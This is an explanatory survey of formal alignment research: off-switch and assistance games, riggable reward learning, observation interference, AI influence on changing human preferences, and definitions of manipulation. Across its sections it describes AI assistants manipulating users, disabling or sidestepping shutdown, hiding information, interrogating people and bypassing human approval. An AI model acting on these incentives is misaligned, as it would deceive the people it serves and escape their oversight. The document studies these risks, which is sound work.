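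This gives the assistant a reason to influence whether the human presses the switch. When it was 99 per cent sure that its action was good, acting was worth 9.7, while deferring to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time was worth about 8.9. The assistant would therefore gain about 0.8 if it could keep her from pressing the switch. It could do so by disabling the switch, but it would gain as much by distracting her or talking her out of it, so a motive to bypass people can become a motive to manipulate them.

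The claim also depends on the assistant being unable to change what people want (θ), which is true by definition in the basic game. If the assistant could change θ, the diagram would need another arrow, from the assistant's actions to θ.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the assistant needs a rule for how likely each kind of feedback is under each value of θ. Designers have to supply this rule because the assistant never observes θ or its rewards, so it can't learn the rule from data within the model. Everitt and colleagues note that the usual choice, a noisily rational human, doesn't describe feedback that the AI has tampered with. This choice assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, which doesn't fit a person who has been misled, threatened or worn down. An assistant using this rule could accidentally corrupt a person's answers and then treat them as reliable evidence about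 θ.

In a real system, the AI might start to corrupt its feedback deliberately. Suppose engineers write a rule in advance for interpreting feedback, and the system learns a separate model from experience to predict what people will say. This model may learn that leading questions get a yes, while the rule still treats each yes as sincere. The system would then be riggable, even though its designers meant it to learn about a fixed θ.

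### Getting the truth by unwelcome means

Designers usually want an AI to have an incentive to make feedback more informative, but that incentive doesn't limit how the AI gets its information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences. The agent is trying to learn her true preferences rather than change her answer, and interrogation may be a quick way to learn them. They make the same point about uninfluenceable learning in general. It stops an AI from intentionally choosing which reward function it infers, but not from speeding up its learning by undesirable means.

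An assistant that shares the human's reward would weigh her distress against the value of a better answer. In the example above, a plain question is worth 5.7 and a perfectly reliable answer is worth 7. If the assistant could get certainty by questioning her for hours, it would do so whenever it expected this to harm her by less than 1.3. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, it would accept up to 1,300 of harm on the same scale. It might be right that she is better off overall. But she never agreed to the exchange, and the assistant may know little about how much she minds, because that is also part of the θ it is trying to learn.

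The same reasoning applies to surveillance, which can reveal a lot about what people want without changing what they do. Designers who want to rule out such methods can't rely on the assistant's incentive to learn, because that incentive is why it would use them.

### Distorting an answer it can decode

An assistant that wants information may still have a reason to manipulate the human, if it thinks it can undo the effect on her answer. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a small game in which this happens. There are three options, 0, 1 and 2, and option 0 is to shut down. The human's favourite is equally likely to be any of the three. Before she states her preference, the assistant can manipulate her or leave her alone. It then hears her request and picks an option.

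Shutting down is worth 0. If the assistant stays on, it earns 1 for choosing her favourite and −1 for choosing anything else. Manipulating her adds a bonus if it stays on, which counts as a benefit to her. For example, flattery might cheer her up a little but muddle her requests.

If the assistant leaves her alone, she reports her favourite accurately. An honest assistant does what she asks, which earns 0 when she wants a shutdown and 1 in the other two cases, for an average of 2/3.

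If the assistant manipulates her, she names the option after the one she wants, going from 2 back to 0, which is shutdown. So she asks for a shutdown when she wants option 2, and for option 1 when she wants a shutdown. An assistant that knows this loses no information, because it can shift her answer back by one. It still finds her favourite every time, and it also collects the bonus. When she asks it to shut down, it carries on with option 2, believing that she really wants that.

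But a different human might react to the manipulation by naming the option two places after the right one. Shifting her answer back by one place then always gives the wrong option. Suppose the bonus is 0.1.

| Assistant's policy | Its model of her reaction is right | Its model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and do as she asks | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulate her and decode the answer | 0.73 | −0.60 |

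If its model is wrong, the assistant does 1.27 worse than an honest one and 0.60 worse than if it had shut down. The result is the same if manipulation doesn't change what she says, because the assistant then "corrects" an answer that was already accurate. In that case, if she wants a shutdown and asks for one, she gets option 2 instead.

Carey and Everitt give the values as more than 2/3 for a right model and −2/3 for a wrong one, which fits a bonus close to zero. But their payoff formula sets the bonus at 1, which would make the values 4/3 and 0. A wrong model would then be no worse than shutting down, so the example works only if the bonus is small.

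The assistant's uncertainty about how people react protects the human here. With a bonus of 0.1, the assistant manipulates her only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of its model. At 90 per cent, manipulation is worth 0.6 and honesty is worth 0.67. The protection fades as the assistant becomes more confident, and it depends on that confidence being justified, as in the earlier cases of misspecified models. The honest policy works for both kinds of human, so it does not rely on the assistant's confidence.

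This example is consistent with the claim that an assistant only has an incentive to make feedback more informative. The assistant manipulates the human to get the bonus, and the scrambled answer is a side effect. The assistant loses nothing from the scrambling because it knows the code, so a scrambled answer is exactly as informative to it as a plain one. The answer would be much less informative to other people, including anyone trying to check whether the assistant was doing as it was told.

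Carey and Everitt prove that an assistant in this kind of game will shut down whenever that is better for the human, if four conditions hold. It must know her preferences, control its own shutdown and know everything she has observed, and she must never request a shutdown when she would be better off without one. These conditions don't stop it from manipulating her. Their main example includes a chatbot policy that manipulates a user and then does the opposite of what she requests. It still shuts down when it should, because it has worked out what she values. But if her values changed and she simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, the policy would be worth −1 to her, which is worse than having no chatbot.

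### Learning what people would have said

A direct way to stop an AI from steering feedback is to make its goal depend on feedback it couldn't steer. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If designers tell an AI to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago, the AI can't influence its goal. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can put its own reward function inside. The designers can fix this by telling the AI to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched it on. The AI can still put its own message inside, but the message gives no information about what would otherwise have been there.

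This *counterfactual* construction works for any learning process. Designers choose a default policy, π₀, which should have as little influence on people as possible. For each environment μ, the probability of a reward function becomes

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h),

which is the chance that the AI would have learned R if it had followed the default. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on what the AI actually does, so the process is uninfluenceable. The comparison robot on the grid learned this way. Its default was to walk straight to the mother, so its goal was whatever she would have said. It therefore went directly to the money when it knew she would say banker, and to the stethoscope when it knew she would say doctor.

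A counterfactual AI needs to predict what people would have said under the default policy. It can learn to do this if people respond in the same stable way in the real and the imagined case. This is an advantage over treating feedback as evidence about θ, which requires designers to specify how likely each kind of feedback is under each value of θ, because much depends on getting that specification right.

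But the method has drawbacks. Predicting a world that never happened can take a lot of computation, although Everitt and colleagues say that learning about θ directly can too. The choice of default also determines the AI's goal. If the robot's designers had made visiting the father the default, the robot would have pursued his choice of career with equal confidence. The AI also still has an incentive to find out what people would have said, so it could still interrogate them.

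The most serious problem for human control is that the AI may ignore corrections that people actually give it. Everitt and colleagues note that this can happen when people wouldn't have made the correction under the default policy. Many of the most important corrections are like that. Suppose a warehouse robot is about to knock over a shelf and a worker shouts at it to stop. If the default policy is to stand still in a corner, the worker would never have shouted, so the shout isn't part of the feedback that defines the robot's goal. The robot might still avoid the shelf if it can predict that people dislike broken shelves, but the shout itself need not affect its behavior.

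Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a broader version of this conflict. If people can modify a learning process while the AI is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI can influence whether and how they modify it. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers must therefore define much of it rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that an AI can't twist. The researchers suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

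Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever alter its learning process. The idea borrows from the AI that planned as if its settings would never change. The AI would then have no reason to prevent an alteration, and people could replace the process if it started to cause problems. This restores some human control, but the control comes from the AI ignoring possible alterations when it plans, rather than from its uncertainty about what people want.

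## What changes when the human and the AI see different things?

The proof that an uncertain assistant should defer to a rational human assumes that she knows U, the value of the action it proposes. U depends on facts about the world as well as on her preferences. She may know how much she would mind losing her photographs but not know that a command will erase them, while the assistant that wrote the command does. The off-switch game excludes such cases because the human knows everything the assistant knows, as well as her own preferences. In the original definition of an assistance game, both players also observe the full state of the world at every step.

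Real assistants search files, run code and read documents that nobody else will look at. This is *partial observability*, in which the human, the AI or both see only part of what matters. Under these conditions, an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly can still best serve those goals by bypassing her, even if she is rational, or by controlling what she sees.

### When the human's best answer is the wrong one

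*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues, changes the original game so that each player first makes a private observation. The assistant still chooses between acting, switching itself off and waiting. The human is still rational, and asking her still carries no penalty.

In the main example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0.

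| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks first. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

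Her answers are the best she can give, but both are wrong if the code is legacy. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code would have worked, and agrees on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking her about legacy code yields −0.5 on average, while running it without asking yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

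In the original game, the assistant benefited from waiting because it could infer from a refusal that its action was harmful. Here, if the assistant has legacy code, it can infer from a refusal that the human is on version 1.0 and that the code would work. Her refusal is still reasonable because she can't see which code the assistant has.

### Why more information can mean less deference

The assistant can play optimally by always waiting for the human if its observation reveals nothing about the situation beyond what hers already does. Garber and colleagues prove this and call such an observation redundant. The result holds even if the human doesn't know everything, and the original off-switch game meets the condition. If the human's observation is the redundant one, the assistant can play optimally by never waiting.

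The assistant does not always defer more as the human learns more, or as the assistant learns less. One variant of the file game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only whether her version number starts with 1 or 2. She refuses if it starts with 1, because running the code would then do harm on average, and agrees if it starts with 2. The assistant does best by always asking, which gives an average payoff of 1.

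If she can see the full version number, she can agree on version 1.1 as well and still refuse on 1.0, which maximizes the payoff from code B. But those answers are wrong for code A, which helps on 1.0 and does harm on 1.1. So the assistant asks about code B and runs code A without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often as before.

In the other example, an assistant fixes bugs. It can see how many bugs there are, while the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. Novices always gain from its help. An expert loses 4 if there are few bugs, loses 1 if there are some, and gains 2 if there are many. An assistant that can tell all three cases apart asks her first unless there are many bugs, because then everyone gains. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. Otherwise it goes ahead, because an expert would refuse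 if asked, and the 2 she might gain outweighs the 1 she might lose.

Giving either the human or the AI more information never lowers the best payoff they can reach together. It lets them better choose when to carry out the action, which can require the AI to wait for the human more often or less often.

### What communication changes

If the assistant in the first file game could tell the human which type of code it had, she would decide correctly every time and the average payoff would be 2. In general, if the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is at least one optimal strategy in which it always defers. If the human can report everything she has observed, there is at least one in which it never defers, because it can then decide as well as she can. When both can report everything, the shared objective gives the assistant no reason to prefer either deferring or deciding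 alone.

A limited channel can make the assistant defer less than no channel at all. In the example that Garber and colleagues use to prove this, the assistant can find itself in any of three situations. Two are rare, and the human needs to know which of them she is facing to answer well. The third is common, and acting in it is good on average. Without any messages, the assistant does best by always deferring. With two messages, it can use them to tell her which rare situation has come up, and act without asking in the common one. It then defers only in the rare situations, which can be as improbable as one likes. A third message restores full deference. (With the paper's own payoffs, the two-message plan only ties with one that always defers, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie.)

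Taking away the human's ability to send messages can also make the assistant wait less often. In the example, however, the assistant switches itself off instead of waiting. It acts without asking in some situations when the human can send a one-bit message, but never when she can't. Garber and colleagues measure how often the assistant waits, not how often it bypasses her.

The assistant bypasses the human only when that gives her more of what she wants, as measured by the game's payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoff may leave out some of her preferences. If the woman in the file game also cared about approving every deletion herself, the assistant's best plan would not account for this unless the payoffs included it. An assistant that acts without asking also gives her no chance to catch such an omission. Garber and colleagues leave open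 whether games like theirs are common in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the same game and adds separate objectives to guarantee deference in it.

So far, the human has taken into account what the assistant's question implies about what it has seen. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this. They think this is more realistic, because experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two about what others will do. Giving the human better information, or the assistant worse information, can still make the assistant defer less. But giving this human more information can now also lower the payoff.

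Suppose an action is worth +1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2 it is worth +2 or −3, depending on whether the assistant sees a good or bad sign that the human can't see. The three situations are equally likely, and so are the two signs. A human who can tell the situations apart agrees to the action only in situation 1, because situation 2 averages −0.5, and the average payoff is 1/3. If she can recognise only situation 3, she agrees in the other two, since they average +0.25 together. The assistant can then switch itself off whenever it sees the bad sign, in either situation, and the average payoff is 1/2. An assistant that could choose what she saw would therefore hide the difference between situations 1 and 2.

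### Hiding things from someone whose goals you share

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study assistants that can make that kind of choice in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An action counts as *observation interference* if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing anything else about the situation, but couldn't do the reverse. Hiding half of a list is interference because anyone with the full list could cross out half of it.

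If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, it always has an optimal strategy that involves no interference. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. By default, the machine doesn't record errors. Without a record, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns recording on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The assistant therefore does best by revealing its own failures, whereas RLHF can reward a model for hiding them from evaluators who see only part of its work.

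An assistant may interfere with what the human sees in order to pass on what it knows. Suppose the human has asked for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If only two of the six versions listed will work, a random choice succeeds one time in three, but any choice succeeds if the assistant hides the other four. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal way of playing this game involves interference, even though the human is rational and can take the list at face value.

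This only seems to contradict the rule behind the original off-switch theorem, that free information never makes a decision worse. Hiding a version removes information only if the human doesn't know why the assistant hid it. If she knows that it hides exactly the versions that won't work, she can infer from the short list which ones will, and she couldn't have learned that from the full list.

Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which applies to the assistant's whole policy and assumes that the human knows it. A policy interferes in this sense if the assistant could replace it with one that has the same effects and gives her strictly more information. Every partially observable assistance game can be played optimally without this kind of interference. The reasoning resembles that for a single decision-maker, because the human can always ignore the extra detail from a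 more informative policy and act as she would have before. The definition has some odd consequences. For example, if an assistant knows that a door is locked, walking past it counts as interference, because the assistant could have revealed this by visibly trying the handle.

**Learning what the human wants**
A human is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. Some of the cluster's computers have graphics processors (GPUs), and others have only ordinary processors (CPUs), made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD. Getting the one she prefers is worth 1 now. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and the right choice is worth 10.

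Suppose both machines on offer now are CPU machines. If the assistant shows her this, she picks her favourite and gets 1, but the assistant learns only whether she prefers Intel or AMD. If she is equally likely to prefer GPUs or CPUs, its later guess is worth 5, for a total of 6. The assistant could instead make one of the machines look like a GPU machine, so that her choice reveals whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs. She would get her favourite processor only half the time, but the later choice would be worth the full 10, for a total of 10.5.

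The incentive to interfere depends on the human picking whatever looks best at the moment. If she played optimally, she could use a code agreed in advance, such as choosing the first machine if she prefers GPUs, and the assistant would gain nothing by interfering. Emmons and colleagues consider such codes implausible. The incentive also disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't help, since the assistant is the one that lacks information about her preferences.

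They argue that asking before every decision would be cumbersome when an assistant has many to make. That is a weak defence in this example, where one question would settle the matter. Showing her the real machines and asking is worth 11 minus the burden the question places on her, so disguising a machine is better only if that burden exceeds 0.5.

*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) finds a milder version of this incentive in a model of an AI that shares information with a firm's workers. The AI sometimes does best by giving them imprecise information, because some would not reveal their preferences if they knew the exact situation.

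The last reason is **to make the human's choice easier**, and it applies only if she makes mistakes. In this example, she is noisily rational, with β = 1 in the formula used earlier, and has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a short summary that identifies the better setting, or the full manual, which also shows how much better it is.

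With the summary, she always compares an average of 4 with 0, and she errs less than 2 per cent of the time. With the manual, she almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but errs 27 per cent of the time when it is worth only 1. The summary is worth 3.93 on average and the manual 3.86, so the assistant should withhold the manual. For a much noisier human, the manual is better, because knowing that a lot is at stake makes her much more careful. (In the earlier formula, a larger β means more mistakes, and the manual becomes better once β is above about 1.3. Emmons and colleagues define β the other way round, so in their notation the manual is better below about 0.78.)

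Emmons and colleagues say the example works because a long manual is easier to misread. But the formula doesn't include a document's length or difficulty. The summary is better only because this human becomes careless when she learns that little is at stake. Someone who has just read which setting is better seems unlikely to choose the other one a quarter of the time.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) also supports the general point. It trained a system to choose when to give people supporting information before a decision. On benchmark datasets, this selective approach beat both showing everything and showing nothing. In two user studies, people working with an AI could also do better when the system chose what to show them than when they chose for themselves, although the advantage varied between tasks.

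| Reason to interfere | If the human plays optimally | If the players can communicate freely |
|---|---|---|
| To pass on what the assistant knows | Remains for single actions, but not for whole policies | Disappears |
| To find out what the human wants | Disappears | Disappears |
| To make a choice easier for a human who makes mistakes | Disappears | Remains, because neither player has anything private to report |

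Free communication is a strong assumption. Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take up the human's time and that she may not understand them. An assistant may also fail to share relevant information even when it can. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) tested customer-service agents built on language models that could write anything to the user. Instructing them to disclose the relevant facts, options and consequences before asking for a decision could still improve their performance.

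### An experiment with hidden products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first score of every product, and the assistant sees the second score of some of them. Before she chooses, the assistant can hide up to four products. This steers her away from products with low second scores, but it may also hide the one with the best first score. They measured the average value of the product she chose across 30,000 trials for each setting.

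When the human chose almost at random and the assistant could see two of the second scores, the assistant did best by hiding four products. A random choice is worth 1 on average, while the assistant's own choice is worth about 1.21. Hiding products became more harmful as the human chose more carefully. A human who always picks the product with the highest first score gets about 1.33 with nothing hidden, so hiding four products would leave her worse off. In a second set of trials, hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no private information. The more second scores the assistant could see, the more it gained by hiding products, up to a point.

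The simulated human draws no conclusions from a missing product, and the researchers didn't test real people. Hiding a product also removes an option, which withholding a manual doesn't. That is why a human who chooses almost at random does best with the most interference here but with full information in the manual example. If the assistant leaves her only one product, it has bypassed her, even though she formally makes the final choice.

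### Is this deception?

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" because what the assistant does can leave the human less certain without misleading her. They prove that her beliefs can stay calibrated, with her confidence matching how often she is right, if she knows the assistant's policy or at least has accurate probabilities for the policies it might have. If the policy changes between rounds, she also needs to know the rule by which it changes.

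Suppose that half the time, one of the cluster's two machines has a GPU. The other half, neither does, and the assistant disguises one as having a GPU. A human who knows this gives a GPU label an even chance of being true. If she doesn't know it, she believes the label and is wrong half the time. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases, so whether it deceives her depends on what she knows about its behavior.

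The shortened list of CUDA versions can also mislead people. Someone who assumes the list is complete will install a version that works, but she will also believe that the hidden versions are unavailable, and she may tell a colleague so. The payoff in the game depends only on the installation, so her false belief does not affect it.

Few people know an AI assistant's policy in the sense the proof requires, because the policy covers everything the assistant would do in every situation, and developers change it with each update. Even someone who knew the policy would have to reason correctly about what it implies. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an AI that chooses which information to show. It distinguishes naive people, who ignore how the AI chose, from sophisticated people, who take the AI's method into account. The best rule for choosing has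 to be worked out separately for each type, so designers need to know which type they are designing for.

Tong shows what can go wrong if a human doesn't treat the assistant's behaviour as a signal. The warehouse operator who can't see the damaged shelf thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the robot's next move is dangerous. The move is worth +430 to her if it is safe and −840 if it isn't, so she expects +49 on average. If the robot asks and she doesn't take the question as a warning, she will tell it to go ahead. The robot expects this, so it topples the shelf without asking. (In this model it can only act or ask, so it can't hold back.) She would stop it only if she thought the chance of danger was above 34 per cent. Her estimate may rise that high after she sees enough accidents, or after she learns that the robot asks only when something is wrong.

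Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could show when they are interfering and let users override it. For the list of CUDA versions, the line "four incompatible versions hidden" would be enough to correct the human's false belief, and the list would be just as useful to her. Showing the interference would also stop the trick on the cluster from working, because a human who could see which machine was disguised would go back to choosing between Intel and AMD.

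## What counts as manipulation if human preferences can change?

The standard assistance game treats θ as fixed, but real preferences are less stable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people's wants shift with age, hunger, habit and the tools they use. Even asking about a preference can change it. People favor a medical treatment more when the question mentions survival rates rather than death rates, and after a difficult choice they often value the option they picked more highly than before.

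If the assistant can change θ, it can raise its expected reward by making the human want something easier to provide. It also becomes unclear what the assistant should maximise, because the shared reward depends on θ and there are now several values of θ to choose from.

### A person with two reward functions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has states and actions, but it adds a set Θ of states of mind that the person could be in. Two parts of the model then change:

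- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind, so the AI's action a can affect both;
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward according to the person in state of mind θ, and there is one such function for every θ.

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person rates the AI's actions, including her beliefs and moods. Each version of her can rate every action, even one the AI takes when she is in a different state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every version of herself she could become.

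Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. If the system leaves him alone, he is back in his ordinary state of mind by the next step.

| Who rates the action | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

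Suppose the AI adds up Bob's ratings over ten steps, using whatever preferences he has at each one. Leaving him alone is worth 100. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout is worth −100 for the first step and 100 for each of the other nine, or 800 in total. The AI therefore has an incentive to convert him. It has this incentive even over three steps, where converting him is worth 100 and leaving him alone is worth 30.

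Making the AI ask first doesn't remove the incentive. Ordinary Bob would refuse, and he would be right about what he wants. But an AI with this objective would gain 700 over the ten steps by ignoring him. In the off-switch game, a rational human's refusal meant the action had a negative value. From Bob's refusal, the AI learns only how he rates the action now, but a different version of him will rate nine of the ten steps.

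According to Carroll and colleagues, we can conclude from these numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if the ratings of his two versions are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Ordinary Bob also can't protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he strengthened his objection to −10,000, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response, and so on without end.

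Another reply is that θ should stand for what Bob truly wants, all things considered, which may never change. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a reward function exists, or that anyone could recover it from the biased and inconsistent feedback people give. Another problem for this reply is Hadfield-Menell's point that people can't simply observe what would really be good for them.

### Which version of the person should the AI serve?

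An AI could instead judge everything by Bob's *final* preferences, on the grounds that people often judge best in hindsight. This would give it an even stronger incentive to convert him, because over a single step a converted Bob would rate what happened at +100, while an unconverted Bob would rate being left alone at +10.

An AI that judges everything by Bob's *initial* preferences seems safer, because it will leave him alone if he is in his ordinary state of mind when they meet. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep him one. If he returned to his ordinary state of mind, it would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

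Serving a person's initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into writing poetry. He comes to hate writing it and rates his new life at −10 per step, but the AI keeps pushing because his original preferences favored it. The result is the same if the AI uses the preferences Derek would have had without its influence, since he would still have wanted to be a poet.

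Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whether they reward influence and whether they allow influence that people want, such as good teaching.

| Whose preferences count | Can it reward influencing the person? | Does it rule out welcome teaching? |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences at each step | Yes, if later gains outweigh early objections | No, but teaching has to raise later ratings |
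| Final preferences | Yes, even over one step | No, but it can favour indoctrination as well |
| Initial preferences | Yes, through lock-in or as with Derek | Yes, if the pupil can't yet see its value |
| Preferences as they would have been without the AI | Yes, as with Derek | It gives no credit for interests that only teaching would awaken |
| Current preferences, but the AI may not alter how they develop | No | Yes, if the teaching changes what the pupil wants |
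| Current preferences, looking one step ahead | Yes, if influence pays at once | Yes, if the benefit comes later |
| One version chosen by the designers | Yes, as with Derek | That depends on the version they choose |
| All versions, each with a veto | Only influence that no version objects to | Yes, if any version objects |

Several of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use people's current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF for language models is closer to using final preferences, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Learning a reward function once and then maximising it resembles using initial preferences.

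Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people, such as the incentive to convert Bob, which takes three steps to become worthwhile. But it can also miss the harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow, and only a system that plans further ahead will count that loss. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But longer horizons can also create incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a person can change from one version to another but not back, an AI using current preferences will have an incentive to influence her if it plans far enough ahead and the new version would give higher ratings on average.

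The veto is their own proposal. It allows a policy π only if

E[Σ R_θ | π] ≥ E[Σ R_θ | doing nothing]

for every θ the person could reach. The AI then picks an allowed policy that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Suppose a pupil rates a maths lesson at +1 now and would rate it at +20 once she had learned to enjoy maths, while doing nothing is worth 0. The AI may teach her. If she rates the lesson at −1 now, it may not, however grateful she would be later.

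This rule prevents the AI from making things worse by any version's standards, but it is so cautious that in Bob's case it allows only inaction. It also gives a veto to every version the AI *could* create. Bob would become a conspiracy theorist only if the AI converted him, but that possible version of him can still block help that the ordinary Bob would like.

### Why the numbers can't settle it

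Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either leave her alone or nudge her to work out. When tired, she rates the nudge at −100, but once energised she rates it at +100 and is glad that the trainer keeps nudging her. Many people who would want an AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the ratings and how they change has to treat the two cases alike.

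The numbers fit Bob's case better than Diana's, since −100 is a strong dislike for something as mild as a nudge. But the argument needs only two cases with the same structure and opposite right answers, and such cases surely exist. The argument doesn't show that no rule could distinguish them, because a rule could also consider how the AI changed the person, which these reward functions don't directly describe. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't explicitly express people's preferences about changes to their own preferences.

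Carroll and colleagues conclude that, generally, each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Designers have to accept an AI that often does nothing or make contested judgments about which influence is acceptable. The AI in these examples already knows every version of the person and what would produce it, so learning more would not solve the problem. An assistant that is uncertain about θ has a reason to consult people, but its uncertainty doesn't determine which version of them it should consult. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

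### Four marks of manipulation

So far, manipulation has meant changing people in ways they would not endorse. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews more precise definitions and finds that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Suppose a viewer likes cookery, jazz and football. Football videos are plentiful and hold her attention longest, so a recommender shows her more and more of them until she rarely wants to watch anything else. She now watches twice as much as before and has no complaints. Russell's social media example involves the same incentive to change a user's preferences, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) credits work from 2022 with formalising it.

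The recommender has an **incentive** to change her tastes if its reward in training is her total viewing over several months, because her tastes affect what she watches later. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating text written by people. Software that chooses maths exercises also has an incentive to change its pupils' minds, because its purpose is to teach them.

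**Intent** is meant to separate systematic influence from accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, without implying that it has a mind. One test would be to train the recommender on simulated viewers whose tastes never change. If it stopped pushing football, that would suggest it had been doing so to change tastes. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and a system can have the same effect without it. For example, a recommender might maximise only the next click while its company repeatedly retrains it and keeps whichever version earns most over a year. That process could select for versions that make the viewer just as fond of football, even though the recommender never plans to change her tastes.

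A system's influence is **covert** to the extent that the person is unaware of how it is trying to change her. The viewer knows that software picks her videos, but probably not that it has narrowed her tastes. How much she would have to know is unclear, since even the engineers may not fully understand the system. Asking her is unreliable, because people tend to agree with suggestions in a question. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They think a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. This division seems too neat, because someone can see through a salesman's flattery, resent it and still be swayed by it, without losing any of her options. Similarly, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that an earlier study found biased writing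 assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

To decide whether the recommender did harm, we have to compare the viewer's life with what it would have been otherwise. If we compare her with her original tastes, every lasting change counts as harm, including what she learns from a good news service. If we compare her with how her tastes would have developed without the recommender, we have to specify what would have replaced it, which could be random videos, the newest videos first, a rival's recommender or no service at all. Even if people agree on the comparison, they will disagree about whether a football fan is worse off than someone with three milder interests.

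The maths software and the recommender can both have the incentive and the intent. They differ only in covertness, because the pupil asked for lessons, and in harm, because most people think learning maths is good for her. These are the features that depend most on judgment.

Changes to recommender algorithms can affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences, and companies have had to make clickbait and angry posts less prominent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues take this as some evidence that real systems may have learned to manipulate people, although supply and demand for such posts probably explain part of it. Outsiders can rarely check because most companies keep their systems private, and a company that found manipulation would have little reason to publish the finding.

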